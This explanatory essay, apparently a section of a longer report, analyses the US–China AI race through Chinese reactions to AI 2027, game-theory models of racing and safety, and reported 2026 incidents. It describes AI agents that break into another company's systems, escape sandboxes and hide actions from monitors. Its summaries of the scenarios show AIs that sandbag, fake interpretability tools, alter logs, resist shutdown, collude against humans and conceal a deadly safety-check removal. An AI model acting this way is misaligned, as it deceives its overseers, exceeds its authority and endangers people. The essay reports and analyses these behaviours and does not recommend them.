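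Triolo writes that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no links to the military and concentrate on civilian uses. Anthropic notes that the Chinese military nevertheless buys commercially developed systems and has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both statements can be true, since a company that publishes its weights can't control who runs them. Military use of an existing model also differs from a state project to build a better one.

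The race might also be a fiction in the sense that there is nothing to win. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, titled a 2023 essay in Time "AI is not an arms race", and Rendall and colleagues cite it for the danger that people could lose control of AI altogether. In an ordinary arms race, the country that gets the weapon first at least has the weapon. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, the country that builds it may gain nothing, and the other country loses as well. Unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection, which concerns whether China is taking part, this one would hold even if Beijing were racing as hard as it could.

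### What Chinese readers saw of the scenario

Early Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* offers a small clue to official attitudes. In the first days after the scenario came out in April 2025, much of the coverage included its technology forecasts but left out the US–China race. One article that ran on the large websites Sina Finance and The Paper reproduced the timeline with every reference to China removed. A video channel uploaded the first part of a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, but not the later part containing the section "Race with China".

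Other readers discussed the rivalry openly. A thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than 155,000 views, and many contributors objected to the portrayal of China as the villain. One blogger covered the theft, the merging of Chinese research and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but referred to China by a slang name. Another writer joked that China, which "fully awakens" in mid-2026 in the scenario, had done so ahead of schedule.

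People in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, although the story includes a coup against the Party. If the leadership had considered superintelligence a matter of national security, it might have blocked the site or promoted an official line. But the leadership may simply not have noticed, since most of the Chinese posts had very few readers. The cuts could have come from cautious writers, editors or officials. All of this is weak evidence that the subject was not a priority in Beijing in April 2025, and it has no bearing on what Chinese leaders thought by the end of 2026.

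### How the story could make itself true

Even critics who think China is not racing worry that it might start. American officials and companies have described the contest as one that a single country will win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as the most competent people. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A Chinese official who reads these documents could reasonably conclude that the United States intends to gain a decisive advantage and that China has to gain it first or stop the United States from doing so.

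Triolo calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his account, Washington restricted China's access to chips because it feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other. The restrictions gave China a reason to build an independent industry and made cooperation on safety harder. As companies approach AGI, neither government will know exactly how close the other is, and each may act on its fears. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to reaching AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

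The history of Chinese industrial policy weakens the simplest version of this argument. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched the Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip industry fund years before the export controls. China would probably have tried to replace American chips anyway, so the controls can at most have made the effort more urgent. Triolo's argument works better for the decision whether to merge China's developers and devote most of their compute to superintelligence, which Beijing has apparently not yet made.

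Scenario forecasts could contribute to such a decision. *AI 2027* warns against the race it describes, but a reader in Beijing may mainly remember that influential Americans expect superintelligence within a few years and imagine using cyberattacks against a Chinese project. There is no good evidence that any scenario has had this effect. The speeches and policies of American leaders, which reach Chinese officials directly, are more likely influences.

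### Catching up and wanting to race

In their January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman separate two questions that the scenarios tend to combine. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Triolo names him as one of their main architects. He now treats whether China wants to race as an open question.

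The essay asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate and sell cheaply later. Two answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. In four of them superintelligence is achievable:

| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying is hard** | A contest like an arms race, in which the first to arrive may have a narrow window before the other | The United States leads alone and can slow down more safely |
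| **Copying is easy** | Superintelligence spreads quickly, and countries need defences against its misuse | The United States leads briefly, and China copies its work and exports it at low prices |

*AI 2027* assumes a China that wants to lead (the left column). Copying is easy when China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and becomes harder once OpenBrain improves its security. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 make the same assumption but differ in how easily China gets chips and copies American models. Neither work explores a China that isn't trying to lead (the right column), which is closer to what Beijing has visibly done so far.

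Whether China races and whether copying is easy are not fully independent questions. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would "likely flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, at least where copying is hard. American policy also affects both, since export controls make it harder to catch up and may change what Beijing thinks it has to do. A forecaster who saw a 50% chance that China races and a 50% chance that copying is easy therefore could not simply multiply them to get a 25% chance of both.

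The measured lag alone can't establish how hard China is racing. China might be about six months behind whether it is racing as hard as it can with a sixteenth of American compute or mostly copying and concentrating on applications. In the first case, Beijing can do little more to shorten the lag, and American chip controls would probably lengthen it. In the second, most of China's compute is still spread among competing companies and their customers, and pooling it could bring the country closer to the frontier within months.

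## Why would a close rival lead developers to spend less on safety?

Safety work takes time, staff and compute that a developer could otherwise use to make its models more capable. A developer with no rivals can accept the delay, but one with a rival six months behind, which is roughly China's position in 2026, may decide against it even if its leaders would prefer a slower and safer course. Several researchers have modeled this argument mathematically, which makes it easier to see what it depends on.

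### How a small margin lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model, which is also one of the simplest. In it, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

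A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and their enmity is 1, meaning that neither values the other's success at all. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by setting its own just below 0.1. That gives the follower only about a 10% chance of success, but it prefers that to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4. The follower then has nothing to gain, because it could tie only by taking no precautions, which makes disaster certain. The leader wins with a 60% risk of disaster. If the follower then steals a model and cuts the margin to 0.2,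 the risk rises to 80%.

In general, overtaking a leader with safety s and margin Δ is worth s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety is its margin divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the same theft raises the risk from 20% to 60%.

In this version of the model, the leader always wins, but it causes the disaster by giving up precautions to stay ahead. The follower only has to be willing to gamble to put the leader under that pressure. A rival that was not trying to win would not have this effect, so it matters whether Beijing is really racing.

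Applying the model to *AI 2027* requires an assumption about how long complete safety would delay the leader, because the model doesn't measure the margin in months. If the delay were a year, a six-month lead would be a margin of 0.5 and a two-month lead a margin of about 0.17. At full enmity, the risk would then be 50% without the theft of Agent-2 and 83% with it. If complete safety took only two months, OpenBrain would have time for all of it even after the theft. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and the risk depends on it as much as on the size of the lead.

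### More teams, less enmity, less information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
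| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. More teams usually increase it, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

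The result for information is that teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, even their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands cuts safety only as far as the average gain in its chance of winning justifies. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. It is less clear whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's. Knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow.

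In 2013 the three researchers thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores within days of a release, so rivals know roughly how they compare. In *AI 2027*, both governments learn even more from spies and wiretaps. If the model is right, measuring the gap between the two countries more accurately could make the race more dangerous, although governments also need that information to plan.

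### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so in this model both countries cut it to the minimum they can tolerate.

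But that formula has no term for a disaster. The paper's reasoning is that governments will discount the danger of misalignment because defeat by a rival is more immediate. Some governments may think this way, but a government that expected a misaligned superintelligence to destroy it would not, and the formula leaves out its main reason to slow down.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, base their argument on that omission. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, it also makes the race extremely dangerous, through war, loss of control or the undermining of democracy at home. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back if it believes the other will, and otherwise race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post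 of August 2026, also disputes the common description.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares states' strategies, allowing for profits along the way and for different beliefs about costs and dates. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Which game the two countries are playing therefore depends on how bad each thinks a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

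### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad a disaster would have to be. Two states each choose once, to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster for both. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Four quantities determine the best choice:

- The capability gap between the two states.
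- The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Uncertainty, which makes the outcome of the race more random.

With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 81.8%.

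If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5. Racing is worth 0.818 × 0.85 = 0.695, minus a 0.818 × 0.15 = 12.3% chance of disaster multiplied by the harm it would cause. Pausing is therefore better if the harm exceeds (0.695 − 0.5) ÷ 0.123, or about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18.2% chance of winning and still faces a 12.3% chance of disaster, compared with 15% if both race. Pausing then greatly reduces its chance of winning but only slightly reduces the risk of disaster, so pausing is better only if the harm exceeds about 8.9.

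With these numbers, both states race when the cost is below 1.6. For two equal states, this is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is roughly between 0 and 1.6, because both would be better off if neither raced. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma, in which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the paper's formulas, a capability gap changes these ranges. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the other columns give the levels of harm from uncontrolled superintelligence at which each outcome is stable.

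| Leader's chance | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A strong leader can accept a pause earlier, but its follower has more to gain from racing past it. For equal states, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 makes pausing easier and reduces the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances much less.

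This disagrees less with *Racing to the Precipice* than it may seem, because in both models a state will take precautions if it fears a disaster much more than its rival's success. Roussel and colleagues present a disaster worse than defeat as an addition to the older model, but an enmity below 1 in that model already means that a team would rather lose than have a disaster. On the older scale, enmity equals the winner's advantage divided by one plus the cost of disaster. With a winner's advantage of 1, disaster costs of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to enmities of about 0.38 and 0.10.

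The newer result depends heavily on how the model defines a pause. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk, and each has a fair chance of being that state. A real moratorium might last for decades without making superintelligence safe, or end with both states racing again, so a state would have less reason to choose it.

The lower threshold also depends on the 15% risk assigned to racing. Roussel and colleagues base that figure partly on a survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those percentages are shares of researchers, not probabilities of disaster, and the survey did not cover what would happen in a race. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave the same speed advantage, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

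The paper argues that states increasingly fear losing control, and points to open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is American or European, and none of it shows how bad Chinese leaders think a disaster would be. It is also weak evidence about the present American government, which, according to Rendall and colleagues, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. These are reasons to be careful with the claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, though they don't affect the mathematics.

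### How people play a small race

Models assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people behaved in a simple two-player race. In each round, a player who chose Safe moved forward one step, and one who chose Unsafe moved one and a half steps and earned more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

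The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players did respond to their opponents. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

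The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in a slightly different analysis. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was instead estimated to raise the odds. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another than to the idea that falling behind causes it. In the experiment, an Unsafe choice also put only the player who made it at risk, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would endanger both sides. People playing for small sums may not behave like governments or companies with billions at stake.

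### China or the company across town

American developers face pressure from each other as well as from China, because they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 after about three months, less than half of China's average lag.

The 2013 model assumes every team has the same enmity, but its reasoning also works when enmity differs between rivals. The leader has to keep every follower from gambling, so its safety can't exceed the smallest ratio of its lead over a follower to that follower's enmity. A Chinese rival 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 limits the leader's safety to 0.4, as does an American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.25. A close enough competitor can therefore put strong pressure on the leader even if it doesn't see the leader's success as a catastrophe.

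More developers would add risk even if none were hostile to the others. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If five developers independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 41% chance that at least one approves it.

The US government can ease the competitive pressure among American companies by imposing the same safety rules on all of them, but it can't impose those rules on China. The argument about China therefore matters even if American companies mostly worry about one another. Rendall and colleagues point out that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that the United States would lose ground to its competitors. These warnings may reduce safety more by preventing domestic rules than by frightening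 developers directly. They may also exaggerate the danger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese progress would slow too if there were fewer American advances to copy.

### Talk and conduct in 2026

The best-known version of this warning came from David Sacks, who claimed in June 2026 that every month counts. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his claim as an argument against overregulation. Serving officials have said similar things; Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

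In the 2013 model, the winner takes all, so developers have a reason to avoid being overtaken, but not every month of a lead is equally valuable. If the United States is six months ahead, it can spend one month on safety and still be five months ahead. Each month has value of its own only if the size of the final lead matters as well as who wins, for example because a longer lead gives a greater military advantage.

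Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits the theory closely. The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing therefore depends on the size of its lead, as the leader's safety does in *Racing to the Precipice*. The competitor could be American as easily as Chinese. A change of policy is weaker evidence than a change of behaviour, since it doesn't show that Anthropic continued developing a model it would otherwise have paused.

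OpenAI's conduct fits the theory less well. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Early evidence also indicated that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, might reach the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some training and moved resources to safety.

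OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

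These pauses refute the strongest form of the argument, that no developer with a close rival will ever stop, but they are consistent with the 2013 model, in which a leader can still take some safety precautions. The August pause lasted two weeks, so the two pauses together took at most 25 days, about 14% of a six-month lead. OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop, because its agents had broken into another company's systems, which put it at risk of lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A developer with only ambiguous signs of misalignment, like OpenBrain in October 2027, would have less to fear from continuing.

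The timing also gives the theory some support. OpenAI found and fixed serious flaws in less than two weeks, but only after its models had escaped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Competition may explain why the company hadn't found and fixed the flaws sooner, although it may also have underestimated what its models could do.

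Also in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Holding back a finished model costs revenue and gives competitors a chance to win customers, so the decision is evidence that commercial pressure has limits. It is weaker evidence about the race in *AI 2027*, because a company can cancel a release and still use the model internally to build the next one.

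## What happens in the scenarios when leaders choose between speed and safety?

In October 2027 the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* must decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which by then does most of the company's research. The safety team suspects that Agent-4 is working against it but has no proof, and DeepCent is two months behind. The story has two endings, and two of the ten committee members switching sides would be enough to change which one happens. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by mid-2030 an AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and a small group of Americans ends up controlling the most powerful AI in the world.

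### The case before the committee

The safety team's first clue is that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes that read activity inside the model also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while it works on something unrelated. Finally, the team has deliberately built misaligned models to experiment on, and found that ordinary training would leave such a model misaligned and that nobody at OpenBrain would be able to tell.

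Less worried colleagues reply that both the probes and the tests that try to provoke bad behaviour raise false alarms. They say the experiments show that OpenBrain could miss a misaligned Agent-4, but not that Agent-4 is misaligned. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. This last argument is weak because Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and runs the company's cybersecurity.

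The worried researchers say that years of progress now happen in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents mainly fear losing the lead to China.

Circumstantial evidence could be enough to justify slowing down. If a takeover would be ten times as bad as losing to China, and slowing down would remove the risk of a takeover but make defeat certain, slowing down would be the better choice whenever continuing carried more than a 10% chance of a takeover. The strongest objection is that an American slowdown may not remove the risk, because DeepCent could build a misaligned AI too.

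AI 2027's summary points out that the company leaders and senior defence officials who vote also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow their research. They face opposing pressure from an angry public and from foreign governments, including China's, that demand a pause. The evidence about Agent-4 is the same in both versions of the story, but in the slowdown version, public pressure and the members' own fears tip the vote.

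### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain revises Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful. Its main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. About ten human alignment researchers, with help from Agent-3, try to check the work of 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 60 times human speed.

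In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

By then DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and his safety experts have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a joint pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them.

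Pressure from a close rival explains the October vote better than it explains this refusal. In October, opponents of a slowdown said that a two-month lead was too short to risk and that a treaty was unlikely. A month later, the lead is longer and China is asking for a treaty, but the Americans now see a chance to win outright. Agent-5 also controls much of what the committee knows, so its members are no longer choosing freely.

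Over the next few months, officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. In early 2028 China's new model, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by letting their AIs run new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

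In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, although the public believes it will serve the people of both countries. Consensus-1 waits until robots can run the economy without people, then releases biological weapons in mid-2030. Neither government controls the outcome, after three years of trying to stop the other from gaining control.

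### If the committee votes to slow down

OpenBrain doesn't switch Agent-4 off immediately. It locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to communicate, so the copies have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside specialists, giving it five times as much alignment expertise. They take versions of Agent-4 saved one or two weeks earlier, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research.

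The isolated copies of Agent-4 can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another. The team works out from their lies that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading an AI's internal workings, and had hidden the solution so it could use it to align the next model to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so it can't plot much without someone noticing. It is also less useful, with a research multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. Researchers use it to test many training methods, reading the model's reasoning to check whether each method taught what it was supposed to. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, reasons in a form people can read, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

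Chinese leaders face much the same choice from a weaker position. They know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that DeepCent's own model has the same fault, but slowing down would put them further behind. They want a safety method that is quick and barely reduces performance. Many experts claim to have one, but DeepCent has too little expertise to tell which claims are sound, and the method it picks fails.

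The slowdown ending has a second choice between speed and safety, and this time the Americans choose speed. In February 2028, Safer-3 tells the President he can hold back, race or make a deal with China, and he decides to race. In April, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is superintelligent. Some researchers beg for more time, because AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments used to show that Safer-4 is safe. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

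In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also draft a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which will also secretly enforce the AIs' private deal. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

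In both endings, the public welcomes a treaty that hides a deal between AIs. The slowdown ending is better for people because one of the two negotiating AIs is loyal to some of them, the members of the Oversight Committee. By this time the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which is meant to stop any of them from plotting against the rest.

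AI 2027's summary calls this outcome a "committee takeover". The committee uses its power largely for the world's good, and poverty and many diseases disappear. Nothing in the story forces the committee to act this way, and some members had fantasised about seizing power for themselves. China's leaders, whose own AI has betrayed them, later lose power in a coup.

### Where the extra time comes from

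OpenBrain has a two-month lead before the slowdown, but it takes about three months, from October to January, to get back to Agent-4's level with an aligned model. Without other changes, DeepCent would be about a month ahead by January. Instead, the two projects are roughly equal in December, and in February OpenBrain is slightly ahead, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

American cyberattacks make up some of the difference. In December the attacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow its progress by about 25%, which over three months would set DeepCent back a little over three weeks. By February they slow it by 40%.

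The President carries out the White House's contingency plan. He uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain five times China's compute and ends the race among American developers. The takeover goes smoothly because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged project.

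DeepCent also seems to progress more slowly in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. Dean's figures give it a multiplier of 200 in December 2027 in the race ending, but only 150 in February 2028 in the slowdown ending. The cyberattacks may explain the difference. The slowdown would have been harder if DeepCent had progressed as fast as it does in the race ending.

OpenBrain keeps using AI for research throughout, so it can do a lot of work during a short delay. If safety research speeds up by anything like Safer-1's multiplier of 20, a few months could be enough to solve problems that would otherwise take years. But researchers need an AI they can trust to do this work, which is why Safer-1's readable reasoning matters so much to the plot.

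### How much luck the slowdown needs

Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the race ending of *AI 2027*, which seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the October vote and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control instead. In a note to the scenario, they say they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They don't present the slowdown ending as a plan, and their actual recommendation, *Plan A*, is very different.

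Max Harms thinks the slowdown ending is even less realistic than its authors do. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, he says the ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He considers only the race ending realistic. He doesn't object to hopeful stories, and has written one himself, but thinks authors should label them clearly.

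Several steps in the slowdown ending seem to need luck:

- Agent-4 has no story prepared that its isolated copies could all tell.
- What it discovered about reading AI systems is simple enough for people to understand.
- OpenBrain has Agent-4 help to train Safer-1, and Agent-4 doesn't manage to sabotage it.
- Researchers find a training method that really works within about three months.
- China considers going to war over the American advantage in compute, but doesn't.
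- Safer-4 is aligned, even though AIs wrote most of the evidence for this.

The race ending, like any long story, is unlikely to happen exactly as written. But humans could still lose control even if many of its details turned out differently, while a failure at almost any of these six steps could ruin the slowdown.

One defense of the slowdown ending is that it describes the most likely route to a good outcome, which may still be unlikely. Commenting on a later scenario, Kokotajlo conceded that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and that a real system would probably find some way to resist. This is a large concession because everything good in the slowdown ending depends on the shutdown.

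### Two American rivals one month behind

Harms also objects to giving OpenBrain such a clear lead over other American companies. He thinks the real companies are much closer together and will stay that way, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo replied that he too now thought the race was closer than he had realised. He still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would have a lead of a couple of months a few years later.

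AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the closer race. Its author, who signs as Steven, wrote it in a research training programme with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. At the start of 2027, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each one month behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists shutdown.

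Competition for customers leads companies to release powerful models earlier. In the spring, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medicine. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. It knew about the danger but told no one. The deaths lead to protests and stricter federal oversight, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses 7% and OpenBrain 3%.

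When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph are merging, and their model, Elara-3, is good enough to test Agent-4. The committee in *AI 2027* didn't have this option. The President orders the two AIs to examine each other. Agent-4 has already altered its own logs, and it tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious too. Human experts can't be sure which AI is right, but they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President shuts it down.

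A close domestic rival therefore makes this choice easier, because the United States can give up Agent-4 without falling back on a much older model and can consult a second AI that Agent-4 did not help to build. The people who decide also have less to lose. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own leaders sit on the committee that judges its best model, whereas here the Department of Energy supervises the tests and the President decides.

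The shutdown comes too late because Agent-4 had foreseen it and let Chinese hackers steal its weights. With help from the stolen model, DeepCent moves ahead of the United States for the first time. The White House then sells most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its compute to alignment and control. After China also freezes Agent-4, escaped copies publish its weights online and offer its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India.

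In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The AIs then negotiate a division of space in which DeepCent's model gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The governments sign a treaty whose first step is to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute. As in *AI 2027*, the AIs design a Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and their own bargain, and they betray China's leaders.

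Humans survive and keep some control, which is surprising given that the race is closer than in *AI 2027*, but Steven also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government is more competent. He believes that close competition pushes companies to neglect safety, but he gave this little weight in the story because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027*. His scenario is therefore more informative about the effects of having several powerful models than about the pressure of a one-month lead.

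Having several models raises the chance that at least one is aligned, but also the chance that at least one is misaligned. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of producing an aligned model, there would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeded and a 97% chance that at least one failed. Steven leaves open which matters more. An aligned AI can expect help from humans and has the advantage of telling the truth, but a misaligned one can lie, break the law, threaten harm and act without permission.

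He was surprised that his ending was so similar to *AI 2027*'s slowdown, and he doesn't know whether this reflects something real or a lack of imagination. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier work and wrote with two of its authors, so the similarity is weak evidence that real AIs would make such a deal.

### What people do when they play the race

Kokotajlo thought Steven's scenario, in which upheaval is followed by a grand treaty, was a bit too fast and too optimistic. But he took it seriously because such things happen "quite often" in AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. He could also imagine the United States continuing to race and winning everything, or a third world war.

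About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo says that the players treat the American companies as separate competitors, which the published story doesn't do. The team says that the exercises forced it to be much more concrete than usual discussions do. But *AI 2027* doesn't report how many exercises ended each way, so "quite often" could mean a third of them or most. Because the exercises helped shape the scenario, they also can't serve as an independent test of it.

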